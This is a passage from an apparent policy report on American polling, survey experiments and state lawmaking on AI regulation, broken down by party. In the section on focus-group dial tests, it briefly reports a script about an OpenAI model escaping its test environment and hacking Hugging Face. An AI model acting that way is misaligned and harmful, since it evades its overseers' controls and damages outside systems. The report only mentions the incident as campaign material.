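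Neither party has earned much trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% said the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of Democrats and Republicans picked their own party. A Utah science teacher they interviewed was frustrated with Trump's opposition to regulation but didn't expect Democrats to do better.

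With trust in the parties on AI so low and so evenly split, neither party can be confident that raising the subject helps it. A party that most people trusted on AI would have a reason to put the issue at the center of a campaign.

### How the gap between the parties has changed since 2023

In 2023, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that they felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share of Democrats who said so rose from 46% that year to 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell to about 50%, judging by figures in Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site. Overall, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 3,488 adults.

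Democrats have since become more worried than Republicans on at least one related question, the pace of AI, with a gap of 22 points in September 2026. If the two questions measure the same worry, the gap between the parties closed by 2025 and then reopened in the other direction.

Democrats have also become the party with less trust in the government to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats were still the more skeptical party in February 2026, unlike in earlier Pew surveys. Voters as a whole have changed much less. Fox News found in January 2026 that 63% of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, about the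 same as in 2023. The obvious explanation for the parties' shift is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it.

The current gap varies with the question, as this table shows.

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
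| Supports formal review of advanced models | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 (Fort Worth Star-Telegram) | 76% | 64% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% |
| Companies must disclose training information to government | University of Maryland, August 2025 | 76% | 77% |
| Favors regulating AI | Vanderbilt, March 2026 (Axios) | 56% | 61% |

The two widest gaps come from questions that invite respondents to judge Trump, who has resisted slowing AI down and whose administration is the government that respondents say has done too little. The gaps are smaller, and sometimes absent, on questions about rules. Democrats' 80% on the Annenberg question therefore probably overstates how much further they want regulation to go than Republicans do.

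Republicans may also be following Trump's lead on the pace of AI, but these polls can't separate his influence from differences that existed anyway. An experiment can separate the two by randomly varying what voters hear about his position.

### How wording and sponsors change the numbers

Competition with China is the industry's favorite argument against strict rules, but about 80% of respondents favored caution whether or not the poll mentioned China. Gallup's 2025 question asked people to choose between safety rules and speed without naming China, and 9% chose speed. In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and about 20% chose speed. The extra support for speed may have come from people who would otherwise have been undecided, since 11% of Gallup's respondents had no view.

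The comparison is rough because the polls differ in other ways, including who took part. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) allows a closer comparison because it put the choice to voters in both wordings. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States lost its lead over China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed it under either wording.

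Poll results can depend more on how easy it is to answer "don't know" than on whether the question mentions China. The Center Square, a news service, reported a June 2026 poll of 2,585 registered voters in which 45% said there was too little government regulation of AI, compared with 68% in Annenberg's survey. Another 23% said the amount was about right, 13% said there was too much, and the remaining 19% gave no answer. Only 1% were unsure in Annenberg's survey. Excluding the undecided from both polls changes the figures to 56% and 69%, so a good part of the difference comes from how the polls treated people without an opinion.

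Measured trust in the parties also depends on whether a poll lets people answer "neither". When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans (Fox News, 2026). AP-NORC let people say neither, and each party got less than 25%. The Fox result alone could suggest that nearly every voter had chosen a side.

Advocates often put a reason for their own position into the question. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, was leading a coalition against the proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws when it polled 1,022 voters in 2025. In its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 70% of voters and 68% of Republicans agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI and technology because doing so could weaken protections for children. In the poll by Demand Progress,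 which was also not neutral, Republican opposition was 21 points lower.

Industry groups do this too. In a 2024 poll, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, told voters that the bill would create a new state agency, expose startups to fines of tens of millions of dollars and perhaps drive companies out of California. After hearing this, 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it, nearly the reverse of the AI Policy Institute's result. The institute's description was closer to the bill's text but included no arguments against it. Most Californians had probably never heard of the bill, so both polls largely measured reactions to the descriptions.

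Advocates also choose which results to publicize. A memo by the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) on the Gallup poll begins with the 97% of Americans who agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Below that, it lists the 80% who would keep the rules even if AI developed more slowly. Both numbers are accurate, but the second is more informative because those respondents accepted a tradeoff, though a hypothetical one.

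Sponsorship doesn't always raise the reported level of support. Verasight's 89% is well above any figure the AI Policy Institute or Americans for Responsible Innovation found among Republicans, and the Maryland program found 77% support among Republicans even after presenting them with opposing arguments. The safest conclusion is that well over half of voters in both parties support testing and disclosure, and that where the figure falls between 65% and 90% depends largely on the pollster.

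### How much voters care

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, and they may name more than one. It files mentions of AI under the advancement of computers and technology, a category that could include other complaints. According to Gallup's July release (2026), that category reached 1% in April and was below half a percent in every other month from January to July. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series shows that it was still no higher than 1% in September.

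Other polls had similar results as the midterms approached. On October 10–12, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters the same sort of open question. Inflation led with 22%, and too few people mentioned AI for it to have its own category. In an AP-NORC survey just before the election, the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

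About two-thirds of adults say the government has done too little about AI, but about one in a hundred names technology as a top problem. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of registered voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. These figures are compatible because many issues seem urgent when people consider them one at a time, while people answering the Gallup question must weigh AI against every other problem.

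The Gallup measure is a strict test of whether voters care about an issue, though. In the same months of 2026, guns and Social Security each got less than half a percent, and no politician would conclude that voters don't care about Social Security. People tend to name whatever is in the news or hurting them now, but they may still vote on an issue they never mention to Gallup if a politician threatens something they value.

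Polls also count some concern about AI under other issues. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, an answer Gallup might well have classified under jobs. People who blame data centers for their electricity bills may answer "prices".

Congressional staff's view of the issue seems much in line with Gallup's numbers. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior aides in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Inflation got 93%, while AI and data centers together got 6%, with little difference between Democratic aides (7%) and Republican aides (5%). An aide who believes this can tell a member that voters favor AI regulation and that ignoring them carries very little political risk.

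Few members know what their own voters think, so national polls give them little reason to doubt that advice. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) is an exception. It surveyed over 40,000 Americans, with samples of at least 400 in each of 28 competitive House districts and at least 600 in each of 11 competitive states. On each of its 14 topics, including AI, most of the policies tested had support from both parties in all of those places. But a sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points before weighting, and the survey can't show whether anyone would change their vote.

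Demand Progress asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support a member of Congress who backed blocking state AI laws. People are poor judges of how a single issue would affect their vote. The question draws their attention to one position on one bill, while in a real election they choose between two candidates and know other things about them, including their parties.

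## Experiments on voters and state legislators

Asking Republicans what they have heard Trump say about AI wouldn't show whether they take their views on it from him, because the people who pay most attention to him differ from other voters in many ways.

An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who hears what. If researchers show a statement to a random half of a large sample, the two halves are alike on average in party, age, news habits and everything else, so a difference in their later answers comes from either the statement or luck. Researchers can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce. With 1,000 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, luck can easily produce a gap of 4 percentage points. Political messages often have effects of that size or smaller, so a good experiment on them needs thousands of people.

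### Party cues

A party cue is a signal of where someone's party or its leader stands. The obvious way to test party cues on AI regulation would be to ask several thousand Republicans about a bill that blocks state AI laws, after telling a random half of them that Trump supports it. No one seems to have published such an experiment on AI rules, with either Trump's name or a Democratic leader's.

In the Demand Progress poll, 57% of Democrats opposed a bill to block state AI laws. The group then told Democrats that the bill came mainly from Trump and some Republicans in Congress, and asked what Democratic leaders should do. About 70% apparently wanted them to oppose it. The poll doesn't show that Trump's name caused the 13-point difference, because the second question asked about party leaders rather than the respondent's own view, and no comparison group answered it without his name.

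Another poll, the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed voters quotations about AI from prominent people without naming the speakers. Sixty percent agreed with a line from Pope Leo and 44% with one from Senator Hawley. This measures the appeal of the words alone. Naming the speakers to a random half of the voters would also have measured the effect of the speaker.

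Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how voters might respond to party positions on AI regulation. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on a hypothetical trade agreement and found that people supported it less if their own party opposed it or the other party backed it. Invented materials like these may exaggerate the effect. Rasmus Skytte tested party cues in real news coverage and found that most people barely changed their policy views, according to PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*.

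*Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* (Chong and Mullinix, 2019) found that party cues have less influence when people can easily tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) tested two ways of weakening a cue. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), clear information about the policy weakened the cue, but encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference.

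If AI is similar, Trump's opinion should move Republicans more on preemption than on safety testing. Most people can understand a rule that companies must test their models before release. Preemption is harder to understand and harder to identify as liberal or conservative, since conservatives have often defended states' rights but also want fewer rules for business.

### Choosing between whole policies

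In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two policy packages whose features vary at random. Because each feature appears in many combinations, researchers can estimate how much it adds to a package's appeal.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI used at work, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

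A proposal's aim had the largest effect on people's choices. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. This slightly understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large.

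Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly. They also preferred rules from government to rules from companies, but had no clear preference between national and international ones. The researchers had predicted that left-leaning people would favor government rules more than right-leaning people would, but found no such difference in the seven countries combined.

That is decent evidence that AI regulation doesn't yet divide people along the usual economic lines. It doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats differ, because the survey measured ideology with three questions about inequality, ownership and the role of government, and included none about party. The proposals also listed no cost or sponsor, though an American voter would normally hear about both before an AI bill came to a vote.

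The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and only 57% of the Americans passed a difficult attention check. Across all countries, the results were similar but slightly stronger among people who passed, so careless answers probably did not create the preference for safety.

### Messages about jobs, energy and catastrophe

The largest of these experiments tested how people respond to politicians' statements about AI and jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024, including 3,979 Americans. A randomly chosen group read no statement. The others read a statement by a fictitious politician with no party label, who predicted that AI and automation would create jobs, destroy them, or do some of both.

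Among participants who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the mixed statement by 4 points, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The researchers found no significant differences by country or political ideology. The statements mostly moved people who had started with the opposite view, so they narrowed disagreement.

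The statements did much less to get people to act. The researchers offered everyone a choice of petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement about jobs did not make people more willing to sign one, and the other two statements made them about 3 points less willing. Overall, almost 43% said they would sign, but only around 3% did. Putting the link at the end of the survey must have reduced signatures somewhat, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust what people say they will do about AI.

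About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no remaining effect on their policy views. With perhaps 750 people in each group, a difference of 6.7 points would probably have shown up, but one of 2 or 3 points could have gone unnoticed. The experiment may understate a campaign's effect, because participants read the message only once and campaigns repeat theirs for months. It may also overstate the effect, because voters in a campaign hear the other side and no one in the experiment read an opponent's reply.

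Messages about the environment had a smaller effect on support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's energy use, one about its environmental benefits, or no text. Respondents then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies from −100 to 100. The average was about 42 without a text, and reading about energy use raised it by 5.4 points. The same text lowered their opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on another 200-point scale, so people's views of what AI does can evidently change much more than their views of what government should do. It made almost no difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist.

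There seem to be no comparable experiments on messages about children, catastrophe or China. The best substitute is a set of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which liberals and conservatives turned dials to rate a script as they heard it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script, which cited warnings about catastrophe from the heads of AI companies, persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script worked much better. It described a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the script also differed from the first in other ways, and the firm did not assign people to the scripts at random, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement.

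Participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. Concern about AI's effects on children's education and development was widespread in the groups. Adults were less persuaded by the argument that AI makes people dumber, because those who used AI didn't think it was having that effect on them.

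Political consultants run many more randomized tests than academics do, but usually to help a party win. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, pooled experiments on more than 1,000 videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. One script predicted that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and promised to guarantee new ones. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, objected that the firm was measuring how well a false claim wins votes. That is a fair criticism of the script, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. A bigger problem for this report is that the experiments measured support for Democrats, which may rise without any change in voters' views on AI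 rules.

### What a cue could do to a Republican majority

No one has measured how Trump's endorsement affects support for AI rules, so the table uses the nearest substitute, the effects of the unlabeled politician in the jobs experiment. It applies the smallest and largest of these effects to three poll results among Republicans, shifting each result against regulation. The largest effect was toward intervention, so the last column assumes that an equally strong message against intervention exists.

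| Republicans' view | Poll result | After a 2.6-point shift | After a 6.7-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58% | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| Congress should not stop states from regulating AI (Common Sense Media) | 68% | 65.4% | 61.3% |
| Oppose a bill blocking state AI laws, against support it (Demand Progress) | 47% to 41% | 44.4% to 43.6% | 40.3% to 47.7% |

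The last row assumes that everyone who stops opposing the bill starts supporting it. On that assumption, a shift of 3 points is enough for a tie. Reducing the 68% in the second row to 50% would take a shift of 18 points, but that question mentioned protections for children, and Republicans might hear a different description from Trump.

These figures also assume that every Republican receives the message. If only a third do, the 6.7-point shift becomes about 2.2 points in the party as a whole, and opponents of the bill still lead 44.8% to 43.2%. Trump could well have more influence over Republicans than an invented politician has over the general public. But many Republicans already know his position, so the polls may include part of his effect, and telling them again would shift their opinions less.

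### The email experiment on state legislators

The best-known experiment on the legislators who write AI laws began in late 2021. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists now at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in office. They randomly sent each legislator one of six messages, all of which included an invitation to a webinar on AI (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

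The six messages combined three kinds of content with two framings. Some legislators got a story, such as one about the growing competition between the United States and China or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group got only background on the think tank. Each kind of email had two versions, one emphasizing economic and international competition and the other emphasizing ethical and social effects.

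The researchers then recorded who clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* found that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28% compared with the background email. The difference between the two was too small to show that either worked better. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the background email, a 34% increase would bring that to 13.4%.

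The ethical messages attracted as much engagement as the economic ones in both parties. So, at least in 2021, an advocate could get a Republican office to read about wrongful arrests or a Democratic one to read about China. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI legislation.

Clicks are a poor measure of how legislators would vote. A staff member may have done the clicking, a click takes no effort, and a legislator can read about AI in order to oppose a bill. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had a public position on AI to defend and companies were lobbying much less on it. The experiment is good evidence that both kinds of outreach can get attention for an obscure issue, but weak evidence about how legislators would respond now.

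The same researchers followed it with an email survey, but only 129 legislative offices answered, about 2% of those invited. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined those answers with case studies of state AI laws from 2019 to 2022. They found broad support in both parties at first, even for some regulation. Agreement became harder as lobbying grew more coordinated, bills became stricter, and AI became attached to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions. The study didn't randomize anything, so it can't separate those causes.

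Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* lists later experiments on different questions: a conjoint experiment on members of South Korea's National Assembly in 2025 and an American survey experiment on AI literacy and public participation in 2026. No one appears to have repeated the email experiment with American legislators since ChatGPT came out, or to have tested whether such messages change their votes on AI.

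### Whether AI opinion is already sorting by party

Many voters still don't associate AI regulation with either party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, a higher share than for any other issue in the survey. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to give that answer.

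Republicans and Democrats have moved further apart in their opinions of AI and AI companies. Republican support for AI development overtook Democratic support in December 2024, a month after Trump's election, according to the tracking survey in *Support for AI Development* (2024). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the parties had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that by May 2026 Republicans' opinions had improved and Democrats' had become very unfavorable. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) found no party gap through 2025 in how likely people thought they were to lose work to AI, but a gap of 4.2 points by early 2026.

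*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People who saw AI as a threat favored policies to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt. These views tended to follow party lines.

None of these surveys randomized anything, so the timing is only suggestive. Democrats may have turned against AI because Trump supported it, or because of what they heard about jobs and data centers in the same months. But the experiments make further sorting by party look quite possible. A few paragraphs from an unknown politician moved opinion by several points, and real party leaders can repeat their messages. They would probably find it easier to divide voters over preemption, which already splits Republicans almost evenly, than over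 safety testing, which is easy to understand and has the support of large majorities in both parties.

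## State laws counted by party control

In the first half of 2026, Republican-run and Democratic-run states were about equally likely to pass an AI law. The parties differ more in what their laws require of AI companies. Such comparisons depend on what counts as an AI law, and published totals for 2025 range from 20 to 159.

### Bills and laws by year

MultiState, a company that tracks state bills for business clients, publishes a widely used count of AI bills. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* puts the number introduced in 2023 at under 200. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* lists 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. For 2026, *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from the startup advocacy group Engine, counts more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

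The best count of 2026 laws so far comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by the center's director (Brennen, 2026), counts 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1. The center had counted 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025, and 159 laws in 46 states by the end of that year.

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | States acting |
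|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Under 200 | About 30 | 18 |
| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 31 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 46 |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by July 1 | 29 by July 1 |

The figures for states acting in 2023 and 2024 come from an open letter published by IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, and include states that only adopted resolutions. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, counts 276 AI laws from 2023 through 2025. Subtracting MultiState's totals for 2024 and 2025 leaves an estimated 33 laws for 2023.

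The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves legislators and their staff, found similar growth in bills aimed at private companies, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025, according to IAPP (2026).

Brennen suggests that federal threats against state AI laws may have reduced the number of states acting in 2026, when the count fell from 39 to 29. But the legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota did not meet that year (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws*, 2026), which could account for up to four of that drop of ten. Ten other legislatures that had not passed an AI law, including California's, were still in session on July 1.

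### Why the trackers disagree

Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) has the smallest total for 2025. It covered 210 bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and 20 of them passed. The Transparency Coalition, which supports AI regulation, counted 73 laws in 27 states. MultiState's total of 144 is much higher because it includes study committees, budget items that encourage AI investment, and laws on self-driving cars and facial recognition.

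The total depends heavily on whether budget items are counted. Of the 276 laws Hayden counted, 43 fund things like university courses and government software. Hayden left out laws on self-driving cars, which MultiState includes, and the New York University center counts data center laws separately.

Trackers also sort the same bills differently. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found 223 bills about government's own use of AI, while Brookings listed 22. A tenfold gap is too large to come from different counting dates, so Brookings must have used a much narrower category.

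Some differences come from legislative procedure. In New York and several other states, legislators introduce the same bill in both chambers to pass one law. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that it counts each New York pair once in its list of laws but twice in its list of introductions, which makes the share of bills that pass look slightly too low.

### How little most of the laws require

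MultiState's analysis covered the 136 laws states had passed by November 21, 2025. Only 26, or 19%, put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Another 65 dealt with deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people), mostly by punishing whoever makes or spreads them. Nineteen applied only to government agencies, and 26 imposed no duties at all.

Even among the 26, a law can be weaker than its title suggests. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act lost many of its duties for private companies before it passed. A Utah law, also one of the 26, mainly postpones the expiration of an older law.

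A legislature can also add to the count by weakening its own law. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it in 2025 and scaled it back in 2026. These count as three AI laws, although together they leave less regulation than the original act provided for. A count also doesn't show whether an attorney general has ever enforced a law, or whether companies have changed anything because of it.

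### Which party's states act

Brennen reports that about 61% of Republican trifectas and 69% of Democratic ones had passed an AI law by July 1, 2026. That is 14 of 23 Republican states and 11 of 16 Democratic ones. The other 4 states that had passed one are among the 11 with divided government. But three of the four states whose legislatures did not meet are Republican trifectas, with Nevada the exception. Excluding those four states removes the gap between the parties.

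| Control of state government | Legislatures that met in 2026 | States with a new AI law by July 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican trifecta | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Democratic trifecta | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Divided | 10 | 4 | 40% |

Divided government seems to be a bigger obstacle than control by either party, as theories of gridlock predict. But only ten states are divided, so two or three more laws would change this result, and some of those legislatures work nearly all year and could still pass them. In 2025 only four states passed no AI law, so at least 8 of the 12 states with divided governments that year passed one. Divided control may delay AI laws more than it prevents them.

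The parties differ more when the count includes only laws that bind companies. Of the 26 such laws MultiState lists from 2025, Democratic trifectas passed 16, Republican trifectas passed 8, and Nevada, which had a Republican governor and a Democratic legislature, passed 2. There were 15 Democratic trifectas and 23 Republican ones that year, so Democratic trifectas averaged about 1.1 laws each and Republican trifectas about 0.35.

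California passed eight of the 26 laws, and Texas passed four. Without those two states, the averages fall to about 0.6 laws per Democratic trifecta and 0.2 per Republican one. The difference between the parties remains, but it is based on few laws. Eight of the 15 Democratic trifectas passed at least one of the 26 laws, compared with four of the 23 Republican ones.

### Where the parties agree and where they part

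The table gives examples of laws from 2023 to 2026, classified by which party controlled the state at the time.

| Subject | Republican trifectas | Democratic trifectas |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Mississippi, Texas | California, Minnesota |
| Chatbots | Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon |
| Government use of AI | New Hampshire, Texas | Connecticut, New York |
| Health insurers' use of AI | Iowa, Nebraska, Texas | Maryland, Washington |
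| Broad rules on automated decisions about people | None | Colorado, Connecticut, Minnesota |
| Safety duties for frontier developers | None | California, Illinois, New York |

Deepfakes are the easiest AI issue for both parties to legislate on. Hayden found 82 deepfake laws in 38 states, including 23 states with laws on sexual images of children and 23 with laws on political advertising. Most of these laws extend existing offenses to images made with AI and place few requirements on AI developers.

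Laws on companion chatbots are the clearest case of an idea spreading from one party's states to the other's. In 2025 only California and New York passed them. In 2026 eight Republican trifectas and six Democratic ones passed such or similar laws, according to Brennen. Fortune (2026) reports that many states want companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to limit how chatbots deal with minors. The parties disagree about parents' role, with Republican-backed bills more often including strong age checks and parental oversight.

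This pattern fits the theory that states copy policies that seem to work elsewhere. In a study of 1,804 state and federal bills with Brown University, the ACLU (2026) notes that AI proposals often contain language borrowed from one another. Trump's December 2025 order may also have contributed to the pattern, because it targeted state laws but exempted child safety.

In the first half of 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington also passed at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI. Nebraska and Maryland laws from 2025 both bar insurers from denying care based only on an algorithm. Such rules protect patients from insurers, which are unpopular, and barely affect AI developers.

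Hiring and other consumer decisions divide the parties more, especially when one law covers them all. Hayden identifies three broad laws, and Democrats controlled all three states when they passed. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the Republican governor vetoed it. Democratic support has weakened too, as Colorado's retreat shows. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms. Narrower bills become law more often. In Brookings' 2025 count, 6 of 13 employment bills had become law, compared with 2 of 29 on high-risk automated decisions.

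So far, only Democratic states have enacted laws on frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois, with rules on safety plans and incident reports. Virginia, a Democratic trifecta since January 2026, considered licensing independent auditors but settled for a study, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Polls find that majorities of Republican voters favor safety testing, so voters' views alone do not explain why no Republican state has enacted such a law.

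In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026), who speaks for a trade association that represents large internet companies, also calls interest in state AI bills bipartisan. But the parties can pass similar laws without writing them together. Brennen found sponsors from both parties on 32% of AI laws in 2025 and 31% in 2026. Counting only primary sponsors, the shares were 11% and 7%.

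### Studies of states and legislators

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed statistical study of state AI laws, and it covers the years before most voters had heard of chatbots. It uses NCSL's list of 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law, to estimate how a state's chance of adopting an AI law varied with its economy, politics and neighbors' choices.

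States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, but the evidence was weak. The result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone could produce a pattern that strong up to one time in ten. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology, the state's vote for Trump and adoption by a neighboring state made no clear difference.

Higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer laws. The researchers thought legislators might not want to be seen promoting AI while voters were worried about the economy. The inflation result deserves little weight because the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. The study therefore can't separate the effect of inflation from that of anything else that happened that year.

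Parinandi and colleagues then examined 32 final votes on AI bills. On bills to protect consumers, they estimated that a Democrat had a 99.8% chance of voting yes and a Republican an 84% chance. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, they found no consistent party difference. At first, the parties voted more alike on AI than on other subjects, but by the last year of the data, AI votes were more partisan than average.

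The 16-point gap is real but easy to exaggerate, since most Republicans still voted for the consumer bills. Final votes exclude bills that failed earlier, including those party leaders never brought to the floor. If Republican leaders blocked the bills their members most disliked, the true difference between the parties was larger.

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, analyzed 385 AI bills to find combinations of conditions shared by states that introduced many bills or by states that introduced few. States with a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population tended to introduce many, as did high-income states with a Democratic governor. States with Republican-leaning electorates tended to introduce few, as did older, poorer states of either party.

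This is consistent with the near-equal shares of Republican and Democratic trifectas that passed a law in 2026, because a single legislator can introduce a bill, and states with many bills may pass few of them. Denford and colleagues' results show where legislators are interested in AI, but don't show whether those legislators can assemble a majority.

The survey of legislators by Jacobson and colleagues suggests why agreement between the parties depends on what a bill requires. Republicans and Democrats were about equally willing to make companies assess the risks of certain AI products, which 45% supported overall. But 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation to lighter oversight. The survey is small and only a rough guide, but its results match the laws that states have passed. Disclosure rules are common in states controlled by either party,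 while only Democratic states have rules that put frontier developers under a regulator's supervision.

### Passage rates in the states and in Congress

In 2025, states passed 144 of the 1,208 AI bills in MultiState's count, or 11.9%. The rate changes little with the definition of an AI bill. The Transparency Coalition's figures give about 12% and the Future of Privacy Forum's give 9.5%, although their bill totals differ widely. The rate was higher in 2024, at 15.6%.

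There is no equally good count for Congress, but a rough comparison is possible. According to slides by the law firm FKKS, members have introduced dozens of AI bills and very few have become law, with the 2025 act on intimate images the notable exception. If "dozens" means at least 24 and only one became law, the passage rate is at most about 4%, compared with 11.9% in the states. Congress would roughly match the states if it had passed one of eight bills, or three of 25.

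The comparison is unfair to Congress because Congress puts many AI provisions into large measures such as the annual defense bill, which a count of AI bills can miss, while state legislatures pass more short bills on single subjects. Timing matters less because most states, like Congress, have two-year sessions, so some state bills from 2025 could still pass in 2026.

Comparing bills on one subject helps with some of these problems but leaves very few cases to compare. States passed 14 of more than 100 companion chatbot bills in the first half of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum listed five major chatbot proposals in Congress that June, none of which had become law. If each had a 14% chance of passing, all five would fail almost half the time.

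One-party control alone can't explain the gap. It helps 39 of the 50 states pass laws, but Republicans also controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025. The filibuster and the huge number of bills competing for time in Congress are more likely explanations, and neither is specific to AI. Congress enacts only a few percent of its bills on any subject, while MultiState puts the average for state legislatures at less than 15%, so AI bills do about as well in each place as other bills.

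The national total also makes state legislatures look busier than they are because it combines all 50. The average state passed about three AI laws in 2025. MultiState classified 26 of the laws as binding on private companies, and only 13 states passed any of those.

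## Seven state histories compared

Unlike counts of laws, the histories of individual bills often show who weakened a bill or why one with broad support never reached a vote. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado throughout the events below, and Republicans held all three in Texas, Utah and Florida.

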